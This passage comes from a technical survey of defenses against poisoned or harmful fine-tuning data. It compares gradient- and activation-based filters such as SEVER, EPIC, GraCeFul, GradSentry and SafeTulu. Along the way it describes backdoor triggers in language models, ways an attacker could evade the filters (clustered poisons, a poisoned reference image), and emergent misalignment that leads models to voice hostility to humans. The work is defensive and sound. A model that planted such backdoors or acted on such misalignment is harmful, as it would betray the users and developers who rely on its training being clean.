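The same calculation limits the harm from any poison that SEVER leaves in. Suppose the clean gradients have a variance of at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, and the filter stops once no direction has a variance much above $\sigma^2$. Then $\delta$ is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a guarantee of this form that doesn't weaken as the number of parameters grows. They also point out that real data often has a few directions of large variation, which breaks the condition on the variance and could let poison go undetected.

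With 1% poison, the worst attack found against SEVER raised the error of a linear spam filter trained on 4,137 emails from 3% to 7.3%. The rival filters had worst errors between 13.4% and 20.5%. They included filters that remove the examples with the largest loss, the largest gradient norm or the gradient furthest from the mean. On a regression task that predicts how strongly drug molecules act on proteins, 10% poison gave SEVER a squared error of 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the other filters and 1.23 without poison. The poisoned examples in that attack had losses and gradient norms well inside the range of the clean ones.

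With 3% poison in the spam data, SEVER's error reached 13.5%. Some poisoned emails were on the correct side of the classifier's boundary at first, so their loss and gradient were zero. They began to affect the classifier only after SEVER had removed other poisoned emails. Six of 48 attacks caused this problem, and a third round of removal reduced the error on all six to 7.4% or less.

Both models were small and linear, although the theory also covers neural networks. The experiments based the number of examples to remove on the true fraction of poisoned examples, which a defender would have to guess.

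### Poison that stands alone

Clean-label poison can behave differently. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) studied images made by gradient matching, the technique behind Witches' Brew. The researchers removed different subsets from a set of 500 poisoned images to find which ones made the attack work. When the network was trained from scratch, only about 8% of the poisoned images were responsible.

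These effective poisons began as different images, and each one's gradient moved away from its own class towards the gradient that the attacker wanted. After a few epochs (passes through the data), the poisons' gradients resembled neither those of their class nor each other. Gradients can approach the same target and still differ from each other, because two vectors that each have a cosine of 0.5 with a third can have any cosine between $-0.5$ and 1 with each other.

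Yang and colleagues' defence, EPIC, first trains the network normally for 10 to 30 epochs. Then, every few epochs, it picks representative examples, called medoids, from each class so that every example's gradient is as close as possible to some medoid's gradient. The medoids make up 10% to 30% of the data. EPIC assigns each example to its nearest medoid and drops any medoid with no other examples assigned to it. It uses the gradient with respect to the last layer's input, which takes only slightly more computation than the loss.

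On 100 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, EPIC reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 45% to 1%, but test accuracy fell from 95.0% to 90.3%. A lighter setting with fewer medoids gave an attack success rate of 2.3% and an accuracy of 92.5%. Spectral signatures kept accuracy at 93.0% but left attack success at 10%. When the defender trained only a new last layer on top of a pretrained network, EPIC cut the success rate of another clean-label attack, Bullseye Polytope, from 86% to 1% with no loss of accuracy.

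Removing the highest-loss examples did not work because it discarded more clean images and still left effective poisons. The output-layer formula suggests this result for correctly labeled poisons.

EPIC depends on effective poisons staying isolated. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who produced clusters of effective poisons would evade it. They expect this to take too much computation for gradient matching, but they did not test it. An ordinary backdoor may produce such clusters without extra effort, because its examples share a trigger and a label. EPIC and SEVER therefore suit different attacks, and a defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell which to use.

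### Two directions within one class

When a class contains backdoor examples, the model has learned two ways to predict the same label. Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, try to tell these apart using the gradient of the labelled class's score with respect to the activations at some layer, instead of the parameters. They average this gradient over image positions to get one number per channel.

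Examples with the same label can have different class-score gradients only at layers before the last internal state $h$. At $h$, the score for class $y$ is $W_y\cdot h$, so its derivative is $W_y$ for every example. At earlier layers, the derivative depends on which units the image activates. A ship and a cat with a trigger, both labeled "ship", may reach similar last internal states, but they do so through different units.

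The defender trains a network on the suspect data and needs at least one trusted image per class as a reference. In each class, the method finds the example whose activation gradient makes the largest angle with the reference's. It then compares every example's cosine with these two extremes. If the two cosines differ widely across the class, the class is probably the attacker's target. Within that class, each example gets a closeness score

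$$s = \frac{1-\cos\theta_{\text{far}}}{(1-\cos\theta_{\text{far}})+(1-\cos\theta_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ is the angle to the reference and $\theta_{\text{far}}$ the angle to the far extreme. An example with a cosine of 0.95 with the far extreme and $-0.2$ with the reference scores 0.04. The method removes everything below 0.05, recomputes the scores and repeats until their distribution settles.

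Yuan and colleagues tested 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, mostly with 10% poison. Recall averaged 96.7%, and the method flagged only 0.17% of clean images. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, recall averaged 99.9% over eight attacks. With 0.5% poison, recall was still around 90% for most attacks.

Two older activation-based methods did very badly in the same tests. Activation clustering, which splits each class's internal states into two groups, found no poisoned images in ten of the 12 CIFAR-10 attacks, and spectral signatures had an average recall of 11%. The amount of poison probably explains much of this. On CIFAR-10, 10% poison means 5,000 images. In most of these attacks, all of them carry the target label, which also has about 5,000 clean images, so poison makes up about half of the class and is no longer a small minority.

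SCAn, a more refined activation method that also uses trusted images, is a better baseline for judging whether gradients help. Its recall was at least 87% on nine of the 12 attacks, and on several it beat the activation gradients. It found nothing on the other three. In two of those, the trigger moves every class to the next one, which leaves no clean class for comparison. SCAn's recall also dropped almost to zero at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. The gradients gave little or no advantage against the common attacks, but they helped a lot when there were many target classes or very few poisoned images.

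The trusted images have to be clean. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, put one poisoned image among the 100 reference images of a different detector, and the share of poison it caught fell from 99.95% to 3.1%. They did not test activation gradients, but the closeness formula suggests a similar weakness. If the reference image is poisoned, the clean images lie at the far extreme, and the method removes them.

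### Clustering the gradients of a language model

Question-and-answer data for a language model has no classes to inspect one by one, so Wu, Cheng and colleagues cluster the whole dataset at once in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024). Their method, GraCeFul, runs before fine-tuning (further training of a pretrained model on new data), so the defender doesn't have to train on the poisoned examples first.

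GraCeFul computes the output-layer gradient for each example. For Llama-2-7B, this is a matrix of 32,000 rows (one per token) and 4,096 columns, or 131 million numbers. A discrete cosine transform rewrites the matrix as a sum of waves across its rows and columns, and GraCeFul keeps the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each dimension, about 2 million numbers. Principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation, reduces these to 32 numbers per example. A clustering algorithm then divides the examples into two groups by the cosine similarity of these reduced gradients, and GraCeFul discards the smaller group on the assumption that the attacker poisoned only a minority of the examples.

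Wu and colleagues' reason for using frequencies is weaker than it looks. They cite evidence that models learn a backdoor faster than the clean task because it is a simple, low-frequency function from inputs to outputs. But their transform runs across the rows and columns of a matrix, where the row order comes from the model's token list and the column order has no meaning. The full transform also leaves every dot product between gradients unchanged, so keeping one corner of it is just a fixed way to reduce the number of dimensions, and another projection might work equally well. Wu and colleagues tried other layers and clustering algorithms, but did not report a version without the transform.

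GraCeFul was tested on four question-answering datasets of 3,401 to 5,000 examples, with 10% of the examples poisoned. The triggers were rare words, a fixed sentence, or two words in different parts of the prompt. Each poisoned response was the correct answer followed by an invitation to click a malicious link. On Llama-2-7B, recall was at least 98.4% on three datasets and between 87% and 89% on the fourth, WebQA. The recall and F1 scores together imply a precision of almost exactly 100%.

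Attack success after fine-tuning was 0% in all 12 tests, including those on WebQA, where GraCeFul missed about 40 of the 340 poisoned examples. The missed examples were evidently too few to install the backdoor.

CUBE, the main alternative to GraCeFul, clusters the model's activations after one epoch of training on the suspect data. It caught every poisoned example, but its F1 scores imply a precision of only 14% to 54%, and accuracy on WebQA fell by about 8 to 9 percentage points as a result. This favours gradients over activations, although CUBE also differs from GraCeFul in its clustering algorithm and its rule for choosing which examples to drop.

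The filter's performance depended heavily on which layer the gradients came from. Gradients from the last attention layer worked as well as those from the output layer. With gradients from the first attention layer, the filter failed, and attack success stayed between 60% and 99%.

### Why clustering fails at the extremes

Discarding the smaller of two clusters fails when most of the examples are poisoned. If 60% of a dataset is poisoned and the clusters perfectly separate poisoned examples from clean ones, the filter removes every clean example and keeps every poisoned one.

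Very rare poison causes a different problem, because an algorithm that must return two clusters may find a better split within the clean data. K-means, a standard clustering method, chooses the split that most reduces the average squared distance to the cluster means. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the gradients are poisoned and lie at a distance $D$ from the clean ones, and the clean gradients also vary along an unrelated direction, in a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Separating the poison reduces the average squared distance by $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)D^2$. Splitting the clean examples in half along the unrelated direction reduces it by about $0.64\,\sigma^2$. With $D = 5\sigma$, separating the poison reduces it by $2.25\,\sigma^2$ when 10% of the data is poisoned, but only $0.25\,\sigma^2$ when 1% is. Below about 2.6% poison, k-means would split the clean data instead.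 GraCeFul's default algorithm merges similar examples step by step and has no such exact threshold, but it must also return two groups.

*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that on clean versions of the four question-answering datasets, GraCeFul kept 79% of the examples on average and discarded almost half of WebQA. When more than half of the data was poisoned, GraCeFul and CUBE each had an average F1 of 50% or less.

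### GradSentry: one score for each example

GradSentry, by Zhao and colleagues, starts from the same output-layer gradient as GraCeFul and scores each example independently of the others.

GradSentry keeps the first eighth of the gradient's rows and columns and finds the 16 largest singular values of the resulting matrix. Any matrix is a sum of outer products along mutually perpendicular directions, and the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ are the sizes of these terms. Dividing each value by the sum of all 16 gives shares $p_1, \dots, p_{16}$, and the score is their normalised entropy:

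$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{\ln 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \ln p_j .$$

This is 0 when one direction accounts for the whole gradient and 1 when all 16 are equally strong. The length of the gradient has no effect because the shares always add up to 1.

A small example with four shares shows how the score behaves, with the sum divided by $\ln 4 \approx 1.386$ instead of $\ln 16$. For the shares (0.9, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02), the terms $-p_j\ln p_j$ are 0.095, 0.150, 0.105 and 0.078. They add up to 0.428, so the score is 0.31. For (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), the sum is 1.280 and the score is 0.92. GradSentry would treat the second example as the suspicious one.

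GradSentry sets the threshold by smoothing the histogram of all the scores into a curve and taking the lowest point between the peak near 0 and the peak near 1. If there aren't two clear peaks, it uses 0.7. The threshold depends on the whole dataset, even though each example is scored individually.

According to Zhao and colleagues, the signal arises because a clean example mostly strengthens patterns the pretrained model already has, so its gradient lies along a few dominant directions. A poisoned example, they argue, has to preserve the normal task and also link a trigger to a new response, which spreads its gradient over more directions.

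### GradSentry's results

The main tests used Llama-2-7B, the same four datasets and a 10% poisoning rate. Zhao and colleagues added a fourth attack, in which the trigger is a biblical writing style. GradSentry caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack, and attack success after fine-tuning was 0% in every case. The table shows the range over the four attacks, followed by the share of examples that each filter kept when the dataset contained no poison.

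| Dataset | GraCeFul recall | GraCeFul F1 | GradSentry recall | GradSentry F1 | Kept by GraCeFul, no poison | Kept by GradSentry, no poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 88.5–89.7% | 93.9–94.6% | 100% | 69.7–73.4% | 52.46% | 89.36% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.8–99.9% | 95.70% | 99.94% |
| CoQA | 99.0–100% | 99.5–100% | 100% | 99.6–99.7% | 77.64% | 99.94% |
| NQ | 98.4–99.6% | 99.2–99.8% | 100% | 97.4–97.7% | 91.66% | 99.42% |

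On WebQA, GradSentry had perfect recall and an F1 near 71%, which implies a precision of about 56%. It therefore removed around 270 clean examples along with the 340 poisoned ones. The fine-tuned model's accuracy hardly changed, but removing clean examples could do more harm if they covered a topic missing from the rest of the data.

GraCeFul had the higher F1 in 15 of the 16 tests. It reduced attack success to 0% in 15 tests and to 0.3% in the other. At a 10% poisoning rate, the older method defended about as well and removed fewer clean examples.

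GradSentry's advantage is on datasets with very little or very much poison. It caught every poisoned example at every share of poison from 1% to 90%, and on datasets without poison it kept an average of 97.17% of the examples. It also worked on samples too small for the clustering methods. It takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example on a 7-billion-parameter model.

GradSentry's F1 averaged 82% when at most 5% of the data was poisoned and 99% when more than half was. Much of this rise comes from the larger share of poison itself. On WebQA, GradSentry flagged about 9% of clean examples. At that rate, its precision would be 10% when 1% of the data is poisoned, 92% when 50% is, and 99% when 90% is.

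Zhao and colleagues also report that GradSentry works when the defender updates all of the model's parameters, instead of training small added matrices as in the main tests. The F1 scores are identical to those in the main tests in all 16 cases because GradSentry scores the data before training begins. These tests confirm that the cleaned data is safe for both kinds of training but add no evidence about detection.

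In tests on FreebaseQA with six other language models, poisoned examples always had higher entropy than clean ones, but the best threshold ranged from about 0.70 for Qwen2.5 and Mistral to about 0.80 for Vicuna and Pythia. The fallback value of 0.7 would therefore remove more clean data with some models than with others.

The output layer gave the best results, with an F1 of 99.8% on FreebaseQA. With matrices from the middle of the network, GradSentry often had an F1 of 18.18%, the score for flagging the whole dataset when 10% of it is poisoned. The best of these middle matrices would have reached 95% with an ideal threshold, so its gradients largely separated poisoned examples from clean ones, but the automatic rule failed to find the right threshold.

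### What the entropy may be measuring

These results may have a simpler explanation than the one Zhao and colleagues give. In every test, the poisoned response was the normal answer plus the same unusual text: ", and click", a malicious link, and "for more information". The entropy may reflect this added text rather than backdoors in general. This is an inference that no experiment has tested, but several published details support it.

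Because the output-layer gradient combines one outer product per token, $m$ tokens give at most $m$ non-zero singular values, and cutting out a corner of the matrix cannot increase that number. With $m$ non-zero values, the entropy can be at most $\ln m/\ln 16$:

| Tokens that contribute to the loss | Highest possible entropy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.75 |
| 16 or more | 1 |

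Wu and colleagues report that the clean answers in these datasets average about five tokens. The best thresholds on FreebaseQA, CoQA and NQ were all close to 0.75. If only the response counts towards the loss, a five-token answer cannot reach that threshold, whatever its content. The added text is roughly a dozen tokens long, which raises the highest value an answer can reach almost to 1.

Zhao and colleagues do not say whether prompt tokens also count towards the loss. If prompt tokens did count, even clean examples would have dozens of terms, and this limit would not matter. But the prompt probably contributes little, because the best thresholds for FreebaseQA and CoQA are almost the same, even though their prompts average 84 and 467 tokens respectively.

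The results for the last layer before the output also fit this explanation. In that layer, most weight matrices receive gradient only from positions where the model is predicting part of the response. The exceptions are the attention key and value matrices, which also receive gradient from prompt tokens because later tokens use information from earlier ones through them. With the automatic threshold, the five matrices whose gradients come only from response positions had F1 scores between 98.9% and 99.5%, compared with 92.4% for the value matrix and 19.4% for the key matrix. A signal that simply grew stronger towards the output would not obviously explain such a gap within one layer.

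The type of trigger made almost no difference. On FreebaseQA, F1 was between 99.8% and 99.9% for rare words, a fixed sentence, scattered words and biblical style. Zhao and colleagues also tested an informed attacker who kept the malicious ending. The attacker failed to evade the filter, which they explain by saying that the ending dominates the gradient's spectrum.

WebQA's false alarms may have the same cause. Its training prompt asks for a list of all relevant answers, so some clean responses are probably long enough to have high entropy. FreebaseQA uses the same prompt, and its average response is only slightly shorter, so this would explain the difference between the two datasets only if a minority of WebQA's responses are long lists.

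The same objection applies to GraCeFul. Its poisoned responses shared an ending that made up about two thirds of their tokens, so their gradients would have most of their terms in common and cluster tightly even if the ending were harmless and there were no trigger. Kim and colleagues found that gradients often reflect the format of an answer more than its content, which is consistent with this objection.

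Two further experiments could settle the question. The first would add a harmless sentence of similar length to some clean responses and test whether the filters flag them. The second would use a backdoor that replaces a short correct answer with an equally short wrong one. If the inference is right, GradSentry would miss this poison, because a one-token response has an entropy of 0 whether or not it is poisoned.

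A fair comparison would also include filters that use only the text, such as one that counts the tokens in each response or searches for phrases that many responses share. Such a search would easily find an ending repeated in 10% of all responses. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses repeated phrases as one of six features in a filter for image-text data that needs no gradients from the model under attack. Across 19 attack set-ups, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones, though it also removed data from datasets that contained no poison.

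## Screening fine-tuning data by similarity to known harmful behaviour

Some harmful training data has no trigger, no shared text of the kind that GraCeFul and GradSentry may depend on, and nothing a reader would object to. A defender can still search for such data using responses that show the resulting behaviour, known as anchors. The defender ranks the training examples by how similar their gradients are to the anchors' gradients. Under the dot-product approximation, a training step on a top-ranked example makes the model more likely to produce the anchors.

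### Harmful anchors minus safe ones

Fine-tuning a safety-trained chat model on ordinary instructions and answers often makes it more willing to comply with harmful requests. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for the examples responsible. Their anchors were ten requests about illegal activities, each paired once with a harmful answer and once with a refusal. If $g_{\text{harm}}$ and $g_{\text{safe}}$ are the average gradients of the two sets, a training example $z$ gets the score

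$$s(z) = g(z)\cdot g_{\text{harm}} - g(z)\cdot g_{\text{safe}}.$$

They scaled every gradient to length 1, since the ranking otherwise favoured short answers. They also computed the loss on only the first ten tokens of each response, which usually show whether the model is refusing.

Subtracting the safe anchors removes much of what a harmful answer and a refusal have in common. At the first token of the response, both versions of an anchor share the internal state $h$ and the predicted probabilities $p$, so before any rescaling their output-layer gradients differ by

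$$(p - e_{\text{comply}})\,h^\top - (p - e_{\text{refuse}})\,h^\top = (e_{\text{refuse}} - e_{\text{comply}})\,h^\top,$$

where $e_{\text{comply}}$ and $e_{\text{refuse}}$ mark the first tokens of the two answers. The predictions cancel, and only the choice between the two openings is left. At later tokens the cancellation is partial, because the texts have diverged.

He et al. applied the score to Alpaca and Dolly, two public instruction datasets, after removing anything openly harmful. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 top-ranked examples and then gave it 520 harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests it answered harmfully, according to a judge model. Before fine-tuning, the share was 0%.

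| Fine-tuning data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 by gradient, harmful anchors only | 46.6% | 4.9% |
| 100 by gradient, two-sided score | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| 100 by activation similarity | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| Whole dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

The paper's best-known result, that fine-tuning on 100 benign examples raised attack success above 70%, used activation similarity to select the examples. Selecting them by the two-sided gradient score gave an attack success rate of 66.5%, about the same as fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples (65.8%).

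The safe anchors were essential. With harmful anchors alone, fine-tuning on the 100 lowest-ranked Alpaca examples gave an attack success rate of 53.1%, higher than the rate for the top-ranked ones. Adding the safe anchors reduced the rate for the lowest-ranked examples to 3.8%.

Many of the selected examples were lists or maths problems. Kim and colleagues found that gradients often reflect an answer's format, which may be why the score selected these examples. The format is relevant here because it does damage itself. When He and colleagues rewrote the answers of 100 random examples as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the start, attack success rose from 13.0% to 55.5%, possibly because training on such answers makes the model open with a list item instead of an apology.

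These experiments show that the score can find a small set of examples that is enough to break a model's safety training. A defender instead needs the model to stay safe after training on the remaining examples.

### Insecure code and bad advice

Emergent misalignment is a harder case because the training data and the harmful behaviour concern different subjects. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code without disclosing it may start to give malicious advice or express hostility to humans in conversations unrelated to programming. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether gradients connect the training data to the harmful behaviour.

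Their method, SimpleLoRIF, approximates each layer's gradient by a single outer product $u_\ell v_\ell^\top$ and adds up the similarities over the layers:

$$s(z,z') = \sum_\ell \big(u_\ell(z)\cdot u_\ell(z')\big)\big(v_\ell(z)\cdot v_\ell(z')\big).$$

Each term has the same form as the dot product at the output layer. The sum covers only the network's last four blocks, which makes the method fast enough for very large datasets.

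The training data consisted of 6,000 insecure coding examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. Reddy and colleagues took models already fine-tuned on the insecure code, asked them questions unrelated to coding, and used the clearly misaligned answers as anchors. Each coding example's score was its average similarity to these anchors. The table gives the AUROC for telling insecure from secure code, using gradients from each model before and after the fine-tuning.

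| Model that computes the gradients | Anchors from the same model family | Anchors from the other family |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, after fine-tuning | 0.865 | 0.832 |
| Qwen, after fine-tuning | 0.604 | 0.247 |
| Mistral, before fine-tuning | 0.431 | 0.502 |
| Qwen, before fine-tuning | 0.552 | 0.535 |

The method therefore works only once the model is already misaligned, and even then it does well on Mistral but only slightly better than chance on Qwen. A defender who screened the data beforehand would have learned almost nothing from these scores. The AUROC of 0.247 is worse than chance, meaning that secure code usually ranked as more suspicious than insecure code.

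The 0.865 could also come partly from the fine-tuned model having been trained on the insecure examples and not the secure ones, since a model's gradients on examples it has fitted differ from those on new examples. The controls in the table change the model and the source of the harmful answers, but none replaces the harmful answers with harmless ones. If harmless answers from the same model separated the two kinds of code just as well, the scores would have little to do with harm.

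Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, provide stronger evidence because they retrained the model after filtering. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. They then scored each training example against the model's own answers, with misaligned and aligned answers weighted in opposite directions. Removing the 20% of examples with the highest scores reduced misalignment to about 40%. Removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%, and removing a random 20% changed little.

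All of these examples are bad advice, so the scores contain information that a simple division into good and bad would miss. In a second test, Paulo and colleagues mixed equal parts good and bad advice. WildGuard, a harmful-text classifier, identified the bad advice almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for the gradient scores. Filtering by gradient scores still changed the model's behaviour at least as much as filtering with WildGuard. A detector's accuracy at finding bad content is therefore a poor guide to how much removing the examples it flags will help.

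The practical benefit was small, though. A drop from 45% to 40% still leaves the model badly misaligned. Paulo and colleagues also found that even the low-scoring examples cause misalignment when a model trains on them alone.

### SafeTulu

Reddy and colleagues then screened all of Tulu 3, a fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples with little openly harmful content. They used only unsafe anchors, 43,469 responses from SafeRLHF, a public collection of safe and unsafe answers. They grouped the anchors into clusters and scored each training example by its similarity to the nearest cluster's average. They then removed the highest-scoring 20%, about 188,000 examples, and called the remaining dataset SafeTulu.

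They compared it with the full dataset and three other ways of removing 20%: at random, by a language model's rating of each example's safety from 0 to 5, and by a version of the two-sided score. The table shows attack success for GCG, an attack that optimises a string of tokens to append to a harmful request. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Model | Full data | Random | Judge | Two-sided score | SafeTulu |
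|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

The headline reduction of up to 22% is relative. Attack success on Qwen fell by 10.7 percentage points, which is 22% of the original 47.7%. The relative reductions for the small Llama and Olmo models were 20% and 14%. All three small models remained easy to attack. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the relative reduction was 40%, but random removal also lowered the rate, and SafeTulu beat the judge by only 1.7 points, with standard errors of 0.6 to 0.7 on each figure.

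SafeTulu also had the lowest attack success on all four models against ActorBreaker, which spreads a harmful request over several innocent-looking turns. Attack success was 3 to 7 points lower than with the full dataset.

Filtering had little effect on capability. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the small Llama's score fell from 33.4% to 32.6% and the large one's from 68.5% to 67.5%. Qwen improved on most tests, but its results on the full dataset varied widely between runs, and removing examples at random raised many of the same scores. Refusals of harmless requests changed by less than 4 points in either direction.

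The judge is a weaker baseline than it looks. It has only six possible ratings, so many examples tie, and Reddy and colleagues broke ties at random. The judge removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of each of seven very different subsets, covering maths, code, tables and science. Random removal from one large group of equally rated examples would produce such uniform rates. If that is the explanation, the judge's ratings singled out only about 5% of the dataset for removal, and nearly three quarters of its removals were random.

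Results for smaller removals support this reading. Reddy and colleagues varied the share of data removed when training the small Llama model:

| Share removed | Judge | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

At 5% and 10% removal, the two filters differ by 1.3 points, which is within the noise. At 20%, the gap is almost 9 points because the gradient ranking still finds harmful examples after the judge has stopped finding them. With each filter at its best setting, the gap is just under 5 points. At 40%, the benefit of gradient filtering disappears, probably because the removed examples include many that help keep the model safe.

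### What the filter removed

Even at a 20% removal rate, the filter discards some useful safety data. Among the larger subsets, WildGuardMix (41%) and WildJailbreak (39%) had the highest removal rates, and both are meant to teach models how to handle harmful requests. One removed example is a plain refusal to help with sharing illegal pornography. A score without safe anchors can lead to this mistake because a refusal can resemble a harmful answer in its subject and prompt. The two-sided score should avoid this, but it did worse in the same experiments. The two versions also differ in other ways, such as the use of clusters, so it is unclear whether adding safe anchors to SafeTulu's method would help.

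In the rest of the data, the filter treated similar-looking subsets very differently. It removed 7.9% of one maths collection and 19.4% of another. Reddy and colleagues compared removed and retained examples within each subset and found several patterns:

- Maths solutions in which a piece of code had crashed were more common among the removed examples, by a factor of 1.7.
- Simple requests to write a Python function were also about 1.7 times as common.
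- Algebraic working was less common, by a factor of 0.7.
- English conversations were removed more often than those in other languages.

They suggest that short, direct answers may teach a general habit of compliance, but stress that their evidence is only correlational. Training on versions of the dataset that each leave out one kind of example would test the idea.

### Using one model's scores for another

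All of SafeTulu's scores came from Qwen 3 0.6B, which is smaller than any of the models trained on the resulting data. The scores still helped models from three families, including one more than ten times as large. The examples that He and colleagues selected with Llama-2-7B also harmed other models, though less. On Llama-3-8B, the gradient-selected examples led to an attack success rate of 43.3%, compared with 25.9% for random ones.

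Scores transferred less reliably between models for bad advice. Paulo and colleagues found that different models' scores had rank correlations of mostly 0.3 to 0.6 on car advice, and sometimes below zero on career and educational advice. Scores from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores usually worked, but less well than filtering with OLMo's own scores.

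The difference may depend on how directly the training data relates to the behaviour. Many models probably learn in similar ways to comply rather than refuse, but the way training on bad career advice leads to general hostility could be particular to each model. A defender can therefore use a small model for a broad safety screen, but should compute the scores on the affected model when tracing a more unusual behaviour.

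### Gradients against activations

The defender can also use the same anchors to score training examples without gradients. This method averages the model's internal activations over harmful responses, subtracts the average over safe ones, and ranks training examples by how far their activations point in the resulting direction, which is often called a probe.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) compared the two approaches on a fault that nobody had planted. OLMo 2 7B had learned to comply with some harmful requests when they ended with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit, and it did so 7.63% of the time. The fault came from the last stage of training, which used 378,341 pairs of responses, with one in each pair marked as better. In some pairs, the response marked as better complied with a harmful request while the other refused.

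Both methods used the same 150 prompts that triggered the fault. For each training pair, the probe method took the difference between the activations of the two responses, and the gradient method took the gradient of the training loss. Xiao and Aranguri also ranked pairs with a language model that rated how toxic each response was. For each ranking, they removed the top-ranked pairs and retrained the model.

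| Ranking | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% |
| Gradient | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% |
| Probe | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% |
| Toxicity rating | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% |

Gradients did better than the probe for the smallest removal, about the same at 12,000, and much worse for the largest. The toxicity rating, which needs neither gradients nor activations, did slightly better than both at 3,000.

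Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradients measure an example's local effect on the loss, a measure that becomes unreliable for examples unlike the anchors, while activations capture similarity of meaning. A second experiment, which swapped the "better" and "worse" labels of the top-ranked pairs instead of removing them, casts some doubt on this. If the gradient ranking had gone wrong between 12,000 and 30,000 pairs, swapping the extra pairs should have taught the model to comply more, but the rate stayed almost the same, at 2.57% and 2.51%. The jump from 3.10% to 5.78% may therefore be partly chance. The published error margins cover variation between test prompts, not between training runs, and the rates after random removals alone ranged from 6.67% to 8.18%.

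*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows a clearer advantage for activations over gradients. The researchers took 10,000 examples each from Alpaca and Dolly, removed the 20% that each filter ranked as most harmful, and fine-tuned three models on the rest. When Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on Alpaca without filtering, attack success on one set of harmful requests was 61.75%. The two-sided gradient score lowered it to 52.0%, an earlier activation method called LARF to 39.5%, and DataShield's own probe to 32.5%. LARF beat the gradient score in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and test. Some rows of the results repeat the same figures for different models, which suggests copying errors, but LARF also beat the gradient score in all 12 combinations outside those rows.

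That comparison used gradients from only the first ten tokens, but Zhang and colleagues argue that the harmful signal often comes later in a response. SafeTulu's scores cover the whole response, but Reddy and colleagues did not compare them with DataShield or LARF. It is therefore unknown whether the best gradient filter beats the best activation filter.

Gradients seem to be most useful when the training data doesn't resemble the harmful behaviour. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo et al. (2026) filtered four datasets that cause emergent misalignment. Probes matched or beat ordinary gradient scores on harmful opinions and medical advice, and were up to 20 times faster. On maths problems with wrong solutions, the simplest probe sometimes failed completely, while gradient scores remained useful. He et al. had found a similar pattern with correct maths problems. Fine-tuning on the examples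 that activation similarity ranked as most harmful gave an attack success rate of 18.3%, compared with 47.3% for those it ranked as least harmful. With gradient scores, the rates were 53.4% for the examples ranked most harmful and 19.4% for those ranked least harmful.

Training on a maths answer can change a model in similar ways to training on a harmful answer, even though the two texts have little in common. But the extra computation needed for gradients may not be worthwhile on real conversations. When Kowal and colleagues filtered OASST1, a dataset of conversations written by volunteers, the simplest probe gave the best balance of safety and capability.

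### Planted poison and data that nobody planted

Most of these experiments involved no attacker, which changes both the task and how success is measured. When examples are planted, researchers know which ones they are and can calculate recall and precision. But nobody can say which of Tulu 3's examples are truly harmful, because each has a small effect that depends on the rest of the data. The only test is to remove examples, retrain the model and measure its behaviour.

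In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested filtering on planted data by hiding 97 unsafe conversations from the ToxicChat dataset among about 41,600 ordinary ones. In a second test, they hid 65 from XSTest-Response. They also added unsafe prompts with safe answers, so that a filter could not succeed by looking at prompts alone. To find anchors, they ran a safety classifier over the training data and had people check the candidates, which numbered fewer than 200.

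| Method | AUPRC, ToxicChat | AUPRC, XSTest-Response |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| WildGuard | 44.5% | 85.9% |
| Gradient similarity, Llama-3-8B | 52.0% | 74.1% |

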